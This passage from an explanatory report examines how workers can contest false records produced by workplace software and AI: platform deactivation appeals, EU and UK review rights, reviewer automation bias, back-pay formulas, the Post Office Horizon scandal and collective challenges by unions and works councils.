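If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks of making it, or pay adequate compensation if rectification is no longer possible. This deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If a driver is suspended on 1 March and requests a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to answer, although it should have rectified an unlawful suspension by 15 March. The platform must also take steps to prevent a repeat, which could include changing the software. Few other rules on review cover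 the faulty system as well as the record it produced.

These are the strongest review rights any EU law gives workers, but they cover only platform workers, so warehouse pickers are excluded. Most member states have yet to implement them.

The AI Act covers the warehouse if the software counts as AI. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, ignore or reverse an output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties won't apply to employment systems until December 2027, and a worker can't use them to demand that someone reopen a particular case. The Act requires two people to confirm certain matches separately, but only for remote biometric identification,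 such as finding a face in a crowd. That category doesn't include checking that a courier is who they claim to be.

Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Employers no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless it relies on special category data such as biometrics. They must still tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

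A British courier locked out by software therefore keeps the right to a later review but loses much of the protection against the automatic lockout. Failed selfie checks are an exception because they use biometric data. Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, warned that an earlier version of this reform, then before Parliament, would make algorithmic management easier to introduce. They cited a Trades Union Congress survey in which only 21% of workers were confident that they or their union could effectively challenge an algorithmic decision.

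The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would make a smaller change. It would keep the exceptions and safeguards but state that automation can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A platform could then rely on the contract exception even if its staff could check suspected fraud by hand. It would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract.

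### Whether reviewers catch errors

All these rules assume that a person reviewing the software's output will notice when it is wrong, but experiments give reasons to doubt this.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied the names and affiliations that signalled a candidate's race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of every race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even some who thought the recommendations were poor remained susceptible to them. Having the CVs in front of them did not stop participants from following the software.

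*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions made with advice from AI systems. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

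*Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), tested a task closer to routine flag-checking. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. A company could easily create the same effect by accident. If a supervisor can confirm a warning with one click but must fill in a form to cancel it, more false warnings will probably stand.

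None of these experiments tested the review of a disputed work record. No worker told participants that the software was wrong or where to look, whereas a picker who sends the scans from 10:12 to 10:46 gives the reviewer a specific claim to check. The 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many worker appeals fail. It is more relevant to a supervisor who approves a warning before the picker has heard about it.

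There is less evidence from real company appeals. *Driven Out By AI*, a report by the American campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, is based on a survey of 727 app-based drivers whom ride-hailing companies had deactivated in the previous five years. The group calls the appeals process broken, says it adds to drivers' financial and emotional distress, and accuses Uber of breaking its promises of transparency and fairness. The "chatbot hell" in the report's title refers to the complaint that drivers can't reach anyone able to help.

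The group surveyed drivers while running a campaign for fairer appeals, and its summary doesn't explain how it recruited them. Drivers who got their accounts back quickly may have been less interested in taking part. The summary also doesn't give the share of appeals that succeeded, so it is better evidence of what drivers object to than of how many false records the companies failed to correct. Uber's general position, which it repeated after the Dutch fine, is that people review its decisions and drivers can dispute suspensions.

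Companies sometimes reverse their decisions. In the small Texas survey by Human Rights Watch, platforms later cleared nearly half of the deactivated workers, which suggests that any checks before the deactivations missed a great deal.

A company could measure its reviewers' accuracy fairly cheaply by slipping records it knows are false into their normal caseload. Suppose it plants 50 false flags and the reviewers clear only 10, a catch rate of 20%. If the same reviewers clear five real cases in a month, and never clear a guilty worker, then about 25 of the workers whose cases they reviewed that month were probably innocent. The company's usual statistics would show only the five it cleared, which might make the software look very accurate.

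### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the disputed record. In the Amsterdam case, two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. How much protection the second employee added depends on what evidence the two looked at.

In the earlier selfie example, 99 of the 194 flagged couriers were innocent. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the false flags, one reviewer would leave about 20 innocent couriers locked out. If two reviewers made their mistakes independently and both had to confirm a flag, only about four would stay locked out, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if both see the same blurred selfie beside the words "probable impostor", they may make the same mistakes, and the number could stay close to 20. Their errors would be more independent if one reviewer saw the photos without the software's verdict and the other called the courier.

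Requiring two reviewers to agree also lets more impostors through. If each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the 95 real impostors, a single reviewer clears about 10. Two independent reviewers clear about 18, because a mistake by either is enough to clear an impostor. A platform may reasonably accept that increase for a brief suspension but not for an account linked to assaults.

Time matters just as much. A reviewer who has to close 120 cases in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each. That is enough to look at a selfie, but not to follow a route on a map, search for road closures and wait for a driver to answer the phone. Nor is it enough for Leila's case, which would require checking the recording of the meeting or talking to Tom.

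The reviewer must also be able to change the outcome. At the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, some managers could correct scores but had a limited understanding of how the software produced them. A platform's support agent may have the opposite problem, understanding that a bridge was closed but being unable to remove the driver's fraud flag. Ideally, the same person can lift the suspension, correct the entry and have every total that used it recalculated. Otherwise, the driver could win the review and still face the same flag the next month.

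Finally, reviewers must be able to overrule the software without risk to themselves. A supervisor who clears a picker takes a small risk, because if the picker was idle, somebody may ask why the supervisor ignored the system. Supervisors are unlikely to be questioned about a warning the system recommended. Atkinson and Collins argue that at Amazon the manager's role is to carry out the algorithm's recommendations, not to exercise independent judgement. However, workers in Cheon and Erickson's study described managers who excused some gaps and edited others. The directive's ban on punishing overseers deals with the obvious forms of pressure, but it would be harder to prove that a reviewer missed a promotion because of a high rate of overturned decisions.

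### The argument over full automation

Adams-Prassl doubts that there should be a general ban on automated decisions. A single rule for loans, hospitals and dismissals is bound to be too vague for some settings and too rigid for others, and regulators and courts across the EU disagree even about when a decision is solely automated. Adams-Prassl also argues that research on people working with machines does not support an outright ban, because human intervention can make some decisions worse. Crootof, Kaminski and Price use the term "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", for lawmakers' mistaken assumption that adding a person to a system combines the strengths of both. It may combine their weaknesses instead. For example, the participants who followed biased hiring advice chose fairly when they worked alone.

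A rule that applies only to fully automated decisions also gives companies an incentive to add a person for show. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation in this way, because an algorithm may be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated. Under the Amsterdam approach, the driver whom Uber interviewed got less information about the software than the three it didn't interview.

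Adams-Prassl would replace the general ban with rules for particular settings. Software could still be barred from making some decisions, such as ending an employment contract. For other decisions, workers would help shape the system before it is used and have a right to challenge individual decisions, and the system as a whole would be reviewed regularly. Atkinson and Collins also propose a right to contest any decision, for everyone whose working conditions are determined or influenced by algorithms. Under either proposal, the picker could contest the warning without first proving that the supervisor had barely looked at it.

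The strongest argument for Article 22 is that it is easier to enforce than a right to contest. Because it is a prohibition, the Dutch authority could fine Uber without proving that any particular driver was innocent, whereas a right to contest helps only workers who know about it and dare to use it. The Court of Justice has also required human checks on grounds of accuracy, rather than dignity or tradition. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on state surveillance, it held that automated analysis always has some margin of error, so a person must re-examine a positive result before the authorities act on it against someone.

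The timing of that check disadvantages one side or the other. In the selfie example, suppose a review takes three days and is always correct. If the platform locks accounts before reviewing them, the 99 innocent couriers lose a total of 297 days of work. If it reviews first, they lose none, but the 95 impostors keep delivering for another 285 days between them. A right to challenge decisions afterwards leaves couriers with the earnings lost to the software's mistakes, unless the platform must also pay them for the days they were wrongly locked out.

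## Appeals to an independent decision-maker

In an independent appeal, someone the employer or platform does not control rules on whether its decision stands. Rideshare drivers in Washington State can bring such an appeal against many deactivations. Drivers who win can recover their accounts and lost earnings.

### A driver's appeal in Washington State

One of the hypothetical drivers described earlier lost their account because a passenger reported dangerous driving but selected the wrong trip. Suppose this driver works in Tacoma, Washington, and Uber closes the account permanently.

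Uber must notify drivers when it deactivates them. *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, a page from Washington's labour department (L&I), lists what the notice must contain: the reason, the internal policy the driver violated, the start date and how to reach the Driver Resource Center, which represents drivers in appeals. The notice must also say whether the deactivation is permanent and, if not, when it should end and what the driver can do about it. The list doesn't include the trip or the evidence, so the driver may learn only that a passenger complained about dangerous driving.

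The Drivers Union, Washington's largest organisation for app-based drivers, runs the center under a state contract. The state legislature barred rideshare companies from funding, excessively influencing or controlling the center's administration. Some of the center's money does come from these companies, but through a state fund.

*FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union handles a case. The driver phones, writes or walks in, and a field representative then interviews them for up to an hour, often in the driver's first language. The representative collects app messages, emails, earnings statements and any other evidence. Once the driver signs an authorisation, the union's legal team asks the company why it closed the account.

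Under an agreement with the center that the state approved in September 2023, Uber has two weeks to answer such requests (Washington L&I, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, 2023). This is probably the most important step for the driver in Tacoma, because if the answer identifies the trip, the driver can compare it with the passenger's description and show that the two don't match.

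The two sides then try to settle informally within 30 days of the appeal. The union's staff said most cases end before the final stage, with reactivation, a payment or both.

If the talks fail, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral third party whom both sides accept. The panel can make binding decisions and award back pay. Uber must show that it had just cause for the deactivation. In American labour arbitration, just cause usually means that the worker broke a reasonable rule, that the company investigated fairly and that the penalty fits the offence. Most American employees lack this protection because their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason.

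### Accusations that drivers cannot appeal

The state scheme does not cover every deactivation. L&I's list of exclusions includes:

- Allegations of discrimination, harassment (including sexual harassment), or physical or sexual assault.
- Allegations of wilful or knowing fraud.
- Allegations that the driver was under the influence of drugs or alcohol, while the company actively investigates for up to ten business days.
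- Any other category on which the company and the center agree.

L&I's announcement of the Uber agreement is stricter about drugs and alcohol. It says drivers can't appeal a deactivation that resulted from driving under the influence, and it doesn't mention a ten-day limit.

Short lockouts don't qualify either. L&I's page counts lockouts of three or more consecutive days, while the statute, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.300 Transportation network companies*, requires "more than three". The 72-hour suspension in Kumar and Narayanan's mock-up would meet L&I's threshold but not the statute's.

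A company's allegation is enough to trigger these exclusions, even if the company can't prove it. The driver whom a passenger falsely called drunk may never reach the panel, and neither may the driver who took a longer route around a closed bridge, if the platform calls the detour fraud. The second driver's best argument is that a long route doesn't show *knowing* fraud. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100 Deactivations* requires each company's agreement to include a quick process for determining which deactivations qualify, and the driver can raise the argument there.

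The companies have a serious reason to keep some accusations out of hearings. Lyft argues that complainants shouldn't have to testify, because crime victims would have to relive the crime or risk the driver staying on the platform (Wishnia, in *NYC App-Based Drivers*). A panel could often avoid this problem by examining messages, trip data and dashcam footage without calling the passenger. The argument hardly applies when software flags a driver for fraud, since there may be no complainant. Fraud cases are also where a driver would most need someone outside the company to examine the software's inference.

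### What happened to 1,420 Seattle cases

The best evidence on represented appeals comes from an earlier scheme in Seattle. The city's ordinance for rideshare drivers applied from July 2021 until the end of 2022, and the Drivers Union ran its resolution center too. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a University of Washington study of the ordinance's effects, drew on a review of 1,420 cases, a phone survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16.

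*UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers whom the union assisted got their accounts back. This figure does not measure how often AI-generated records are wrong, because over half the cases concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence, a scanned document in place of an original, or a false finding in an automated background check. Only the last of these is a false record, whereas a driver who returns to work after renewing a licence has fixed a real problem.

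About 44% of the cases concerned passenger or vehicle safety, including complaints and reports of reckless driving, and the other 56% concerned minor issues such as paperwork. If these shares also hold for the drivers the union assisted, the minor cases alone cannot explain the 80% reactivation rate. Even if every driver with a minor issue got back on the app, another 24 of every 100 drivers must have won reactivation in safety cases, which is 24 out of 44, or about 55%. That share would be higher if some of the minor cases failed. As in the Texas survey, though, a driver who got an account back was not necessarily innocent.

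Lyft objected that the study had a "flawed methodology" because it considered only cases at the center and ignored other ways to request a review. This selection could bias the result in either direction. The center would have seen harder cases if drivers with obvious mistakes in their files got them fixed through the company's support line, and easier ones if drivers who knew they were guilty never contacted the union. FareShare states in its introduction that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations "upon appeal", but the figure covers only drivers who had the union's help.

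Lyft also disputed the study's finding on race. The companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. The researchers concluded that the companies had more often removed drivers of colour for problems that could be resolved. That is plausible, but the groups may also have differed in who sought help or what the companies accused them of.

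Drivers who eventually returned had been suspended for a median of 111 days. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, said that two drunk passengers attacked him after he stopped so that one of them could be sick. The police dropped the case and found him not at fault, but Uber had already deactivated him and was not obliged to act on their finding. He got no answer until the center helped him in March 2023. Uber restored his account that August, about ten months after closing it and long after the police had cleared him.

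### Calculating back pay

Back pay makes a long wait less damaging. The union's lawyers add up what the driver earned in the 12 weeks before the deactivation and divide by 84, the number of days in that period. They then multiply this daily average by the number of days the driver was locked out:

back pay = (earnings in the previous 12 weeks / 84) × days locked out.

A driver who earned $10,080 in those 12 weeks averaged $120 a day. The claim for a 111-day lockout would be $13,320 before interest.

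Earnings should be divided by calendar days because the average is then multiplied by 111 calendar days. If the driver worked 60 of the 84 days, using the average per working day, $168, would inflate the claim to $18,648. The formula can also understate a loss. If the same driver had been ill for three of the 12 weeks, the earnings would have been $7,560, the daily average $90 and the claim only $9,990. Counting medical leave in an employee's productivity score causes the same distortion.

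Seattle's expired rules also added 12% interest and set a default of $200 a day when the company neither supplied the driver's earnings nor accepted the driver's own figures. For 111 days the default came to $22,200, so withholding the records of a driver who earned $120 a day could have cost the company an extra $8,880. If simple interest ran on each day's loss until the driver returned, it would have added about $240 to the $13,320 in lost earnings. The state law that replaced the Seattle scheme sets neither an interest rate nor a default, and leaves the formula to the agreement between each company and the center.

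By the time of the FareShare study, the union had helped more than 1,400 drivers get back on the apps and recovered about $3.5 million under the two laws. That averages $2,500 per reactivated driver, or about 21 days' pay at $120 a day, but the median wait in the Seattle study was 111 days. Many drivers presumably settled for less than the formula would give them or accepted reactivation without money.

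### A tool for proving lost earnings

Drivers who claim back pay have to prove what they earned, but the proof is often inside the app that has locked them out. Field representatives used to photograph 12 weeks of earnings screens, if the driver could still open them, and the legal team copied the numbers into a spreadsheet. One staff member described losing track of whether a screen showed August of this year or last.

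Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare to replace this work. A driver logs in to Uber or Lyft through the tool, an outside data service copies the trip and earnings records, and the software calculates the claim. In a three-month trial from the end of December 2024, 122 users connected 178 accounts. When the tool worked, collecting earnings took two to three minutes instead of 20 to 25, and producing a report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours. It failed to import data from 35 accounts (20%), and the lawyers kept asking for screenshots as a backup.

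The imported records also helped the lawyers check the companies' evidence. In one case, a company's records omitted a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the lawyers used the coordinates in the driver's data to show that the trip had taken place.

Many drivers were wary of connecting their accounts to outside software. Uber's security system sometimes added to their worry by emailing a warning about the login. One warning gave the driver's location as Chicago when the driver was sitting in the union's office near Seattle. The data service probably caused the mismatch, but a driver whom Uber has already locked out has good reason to fear another suspicious entry. The consent form, which the researchers' universities required, also intimidated some drivers, especially those who didn't read English well.

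The trial measured time and errors in preparing claims. It did not test whether drivers with a FareShare report won more often or recovered more money.

### Seattle's newer law for couriers

Seattle has a separate ordinance for most other app work, including food delivery, cleaning and dog walking. It took effect on 1 January 2025 and doesn't cover rideshare drivers, who have the state scheme. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025), a company must usually give 14 days' notice that identifies the incident, hand over the records it relied on, and answer an appeal within 14 days.

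That first appeal goes to the company itself. A courier who loses can complain to the Office of Labor Standards, a city agency, but until 1 June 2027 the agency can investigate only whether the company followed the procedure or retaliated, not whether it had an acceptable reason for the deactivation. If a company wrongly deactivates a courier over a misread route but sends every notice on time, the agency can do nothing about the misreading. The courier can sue, unless the company's terms require arbitration.

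The notice period has a large exception for "egregious misconduct", which lets a company deactivate a courier first and investigate within 14 days. The guide warns that companies may apply the phrase beyond violence, treating a longer route as fraud or a failed selfie check as a security problem. Most of the deactivations that reach the agency are of this kind. The couriers with the most doubtful software flags may therefore lose access without warning.

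The guide also reproduces a warning that a courier "purposefully took more time to pick up and deliver the order than required". As with Uber's detour flags, the app can measure the delay but not the intention. The company doesn't have to offer an appeal because the warning doesn't deactivate the courier. The guide advises couriers to dispute it anyway and save a copy, in case the company cites it later.

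Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued in 2024 to block Seattle's deactivation ordinance. They argued that it was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. On 4 March 2026 a panel of the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). The panel held that the law regulates conduct, namely unwarranted deactivation, and gives companies fair notice of which grounds are reasonably related to safety and efficiency. It was reviewing a refusal to block the law during the lawsuit, so the lawsuit may continue.

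In the first 14 months, 249 workers asked the agency about the law. The agency helped more than 30 workers get reactivated and made companies repeat the process in more than 20 cases. Repeating the process gives the worker another chance to present evidence, but the company can reach the same decision.

### Conflicting figures from New York

An appeals system is hard to judge from its reported success rate. For example, Wishnia reports that in October 2025 two organisations gave opposite accounts of what happens when New York City's rideshare drivers appeal.

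| Source | Who is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Drivers Guild | Cases the Guild opened in 2024 | More than 4,000 drivers reinstated, or 90% |
| New York Taxi Workers Alliance and a legal defence fund | 154 surveyed drivers who appealed to Uber | 95% still deactivated |
| The same survey | 86 surveyed drivers who appealed to Lyft | 98% still deactivated |

Both organisations had an interest in the outcome. Uber has partly funded the Guild, which opposed a city bill to restrict deactivations. The Alliance, which also represents yellow-cab drivers, supported the bill. The Guild suggested that fraud had affected the Alliance's survey, and the Alliance called the Guild a company union.

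The figures could still all be accurate. The Guild says that drivers often lose access over a late vehicle inspection or missing licence papers and return once they fix the problem. The survey was aimed at deactivated drivers, so those who quickly returned to work were less likely to be in it. Over a third of respondents said they had lost access because of customer complaints, and even the Guild considers those deactivations harder to overturn.

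Uber could not confirm the figure of 4,000 and said it might include drivers it had deactivated more than a year earlier. Uber said it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, which Wishnia estimates at about 1,500 people. At that pace there would be about 3,000 a year, fewer than the Guild says it got reinstated, so the Guild seems to have counted more than recent permanent deactivations.

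If companies had to publish how many drivers they deactivated for each reason, such as expired documents, failed identity checks or customer complaints, and how many in each group won an appeal, outsiders could see which records were unreliable. Colorado's 2024 rideshare law requires periodic reports on deactivations, but settling New York's argument would require that level of detail.

On 29 January 2026, 46 of the council's 51 members voted to override Mayor Eric Adams's veto, and the bill became law (PoliticsNY's *Uber, Lyft drivers celebrate as City Council overrides Adams’ veto* (2026)). From 28 July 2026, the law prohibits Uber and Lyft from deactivating drivers without just cause and generally requires advance notice (Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026)). It too makes exceptions, allowing a company to act immediately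 in cases of fraud or account sharing (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024)). Detour flags and failed selfie checks lead to these same accusations.

### Australia's national tribunal

Australia lets platform workers challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that also hears employees' unfair dismissal claims. The right applies to deactivations since 26 February 2025, and the worker must have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. Three 2026 decisions summarised by the website FairWorkMate show how claims can fail before anyone examines the platform's evidence.

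| Decision | The claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 FWC 3061 | An Uber driver first dated the deactivation to June 2026, then to July 2020 | Dismissed, because the account closed before the law applied |
| 2026 FWC 2801 | An Uber Eats worker alleged deactivation in June 2026, but had not worked on the app since March 2025 | A preliminary view, apparently against the worker even if the June date was right |
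| 2026 FWC 3048 | A worker sent an incomplete form without the fee or a request to waive it | Dismissed after the worker did not reply to the Commission |

FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) describes the first case, in which a driver returned to Australia from overseas and found their account closed. The second case, also on FairWorkMate, shows that someone whose access ended long ago may not know what day the platform deactivated them, even though the claim depends on that date. The third claimant, according to FairWorkMate, ignored several warnings that the Commission might dismiss the case. Three decisions can't show how often workers win, and settled claims may never produce a published decision.

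Deactivation claims seem to be rare compared with unfair dismissal claims. Another case on FairWorkMate is numbered UDE2026/146, which suggests at least 146 deactivation claims in 2026 if the Fair Work Commission numbers them consecutively. The Commission received 4,841 unfair dismissal applications in the last three months of 2025 alone, according to its *Quarterly report FWO 2nd quarter 2025-26*.

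The Commission handles all these claims, and its general manager, Murray Furlong, called the growth in its workload "unsustainable" in The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. He said more people were bringing dismissal claims without a lawyer, often after reading AI-generated content about their rights. AI makes claims easier to write, but a backlog would hurt locked-out drivers more than most because they can't work on the platform while they wait.

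### Who must prove that the record is right

Often neither side can fully prove what happened, so the result depends on which of them has to.

| Procedure | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| Washington's panel | The company must show just cause |
| Seattle's 2025 ordinance | The company must show that the worker more likely than not violated its policy |
| British unfair dismissal claim over misconduct | The employer must show its reason, and the tribunal asks whether it believed in the misconduct on reasonable grounds |
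| Criminal trial in England and Wales | The prosecution must prove guilt, but the court presumes that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not |

Under Seattle's standard, a flag alone would not be enough in the earlier selfie example, in which the software flagged 194 couriers and 95 of them were impostors. A flagged courier was 49% likely to be an impostor, just short of "more likely than not", so the platform would need other evidence, such as a person's comparison of the photos. But if impostors made up 500 of the 10,000 checks, 83% of the flags would be correct. A decision-maker who relied on that percentage alone would rule against every flagged courier, including the 95 innocent ones, so the burden of proof protects innocent workers only if somebody examines each case individually.

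Seattle also requires a company to keep a file on each deactivation for three years. If the company doesn't, or if it fails to give the worker the required records, the law presumes that it violated the ordinance unless it proves otherwise. Like the American duty to delete background-check entries that nobody can verify, this rule makes missing evidence count against whoever keeps the record.

The British test is much less favourable to someone with a false record. Suppose Leila works in Britain, has been with her employer long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and takes the employer to an employment tribunal. The tribunal would ask whether the employer genuinely believed, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, that she had forgotten to send the safety notice. It would not decide whether she had in fact forgotten. The HR officer could point to a matching meeting note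 and annual review. Leila's best reply is that a reasonable investigator would have played the recording or asked Tom. If the tribunal thinks the employer did enough, she can lose even though the note is false.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In Britain, a presumption in favour of software contributed to the wrongful conviction of subpostmasters, who ran local Post Office branches. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, used no machine learning, but it showed shortfalls in their accounts when no money was missing. Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Parliament quashed the convictions by an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

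Unlike many deactivated drivers, the subpostmasters had a hearing before an independent court, but they had no access to the system. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, under the common law, a court presumes a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could say that the shortfall was false, but to overcome the presumption they needed signs of a fault, such as error logs or reports of the same problem at other branches, and the Post Office controlled that material. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that defendants in general are unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system.

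General reliability also doesn't show that a particular entry is correct. As with the selfie checks, software that is almost always right can still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court, because only branches with a shortfall end up there.

The government has instead blamed the injustices on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court (DIGIT). But the presumption gives a dishonest prosecutor more to gain from hiding error logs, even though one could hide them under any rule. It let the Post Office rely on Horizon while staying silent about its faults, and that silence would have weakened the Post Office's case if it had needed to prove that Horizon worked.

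Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025 and proposed treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. A practical reason for this distinction is that almost every trial now involves some digital record, and proving that every phone worked would take a lot of court time.

On 10 March 2026, nearly a year after the consultation closed, the House of Lords debated an amendment to remove the presumption. The amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described the rules in France and Germany. In France, parties must show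 that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt".

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Kidron asked how, under any new process, a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), dated 29 June, made the next changes to the rules. It did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay, where a new test for computer evidence might be expected.

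The Post Office opposed the first appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the convicted subpostmaster in the case had died and that her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

Arbuthnot also asked the minister to change the rules for civil courts. Such a change would not automatically help someone like Leila, because employment tribunals have their own procedural rules.

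## Challenges by unions, works councils and regulators

A driver who wins an appeal gets their account back, but if a faulty scanner or a badly written rule caused the error, other workers can face the same accusation and have to appeal separately. Individual challenges rarely reveal such faults, because each worker sees only their own records. They also give workers no say in whether a rule, such as a 30-minute limit on idle time, is reasonable. Unions, regulators and works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them within a company) can address both problems, although many of their successes change a system without correcting any individual worker's records.

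### How pooled records reveal a fault

Suppose 16 warehouse pickers take whichever scanner is free, and scanner 118 drops its connection more often than the rest. In a month, each picker uses it for five shifts and other scanners for 15. The system records 36 idle periods, or just over two per picker. A supervisor who opens one picker's file sees someone who stops working about twice a month. Sorting all the entries by scanner gives a different picture:

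| The same 16 pickers | Shifts | Idle periods | Per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With scanner 118 | 80 | 24 | 30 |
| With any other scanner | 240 | 12 | 5 |

The same pickers have six times as many idle periods per shift with scanner 118 as with other scanners, which suggests that the pickers aren't causing them. The cause could still be something near the scanner, such as a conveyor that jams, but that would not be the pickers' fault either.

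At the ordinary rate, 80 shifts would have produced four idle periods, so about 20 of the 24 are probably false, but the pooled figures don't show which ones. The employer would have to check each entry against the unattributed scans or, if it has deleted the logs, remove all 24 and excuse about four real pauses.

The employer already has this data and could make the comparison in minutes. Workers need to pool their records only because employers often don't make that comparison.

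A similar fault affected couriers for the delivery app Glovo in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the Italian data protection authority, a bug closed the app during selfie checks and the company's servers recorded each closure as a failed attempt. This could lead to a courier being blocked without justification. A courier would have known only that their own check had failed. The company, which could see everyone's results, suspended the checks in July 2022.

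### Co-determination in Germany

In Germany, a works council can block monitoring software. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this right, called co-determination, to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. The right would cover the warehouse scanners and a call-scoring program, whether or not they count as AI.

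If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee with members from both sides and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one.

The resulting agreement could settle in advance much of what the picker had to fight for, such as how long the employer keeps raw logs and whether a supervisor must ask about a gap before issuing a warning. But a clause banning the use of scan data for discipline might not keep that data out of a dismissal case. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that a works agreement cannot stop judges from considering evidence that procedural law allows. In that case, an employer relied on evidence from a gate camera to defend its dismissal of a foundry worker who, it said, had left before an extra shift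 and still expected pay for it.

German law also gives works councils a role in individual cases. An employer must give the council its reasons before dismissing anyone, or the dismissal is void. For an ordinary dismissal, the council has a week to respond. If Leila worked in Germany, her works council could use that week to ask Tom about the safety notice. The council usually can't veto the dismissal, but it could catch the false record before she loses her job. This protection applies only where employees have elected a council, and most small workplaces have none.

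No published figures appear to show how often works councils get a false record corrected. The available experiment concerns the design of algorithmic management systems. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a 2025 OECD working paper by Milanez, reports on a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated system whose settings could be altered to affect both productivity and job quality. After consultation, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design they thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

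This result is encouraging, but it is based on the participants' own judgement of a simulation, and Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries. The experiment also took place in firms with works councils, so it provides little evidence about workplaces where managers can ignore workers' suggestions. It did not test whether consultation leads to fewer false records.

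### Platform workers' representatives and Article 80

The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives weaker powers than German co-determination does. A platform must inform and consult the representatives of its employees before it introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially changes them. It must hear their views but can proceed without their agreement. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover its introduction and design.

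Some of the directive's other rules could help workers find shared faults:

- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions by their automated systems affect workers, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.
- Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives, as long as the cost is proportionate.
- Platforms must provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another and their representatives.

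The private channel may matter most, because couriers have no shared workplace where they might learn that many of them failed the same selfie check. Where national law or practice allows, a representative can also request a review of a decision on a worker's behalf.

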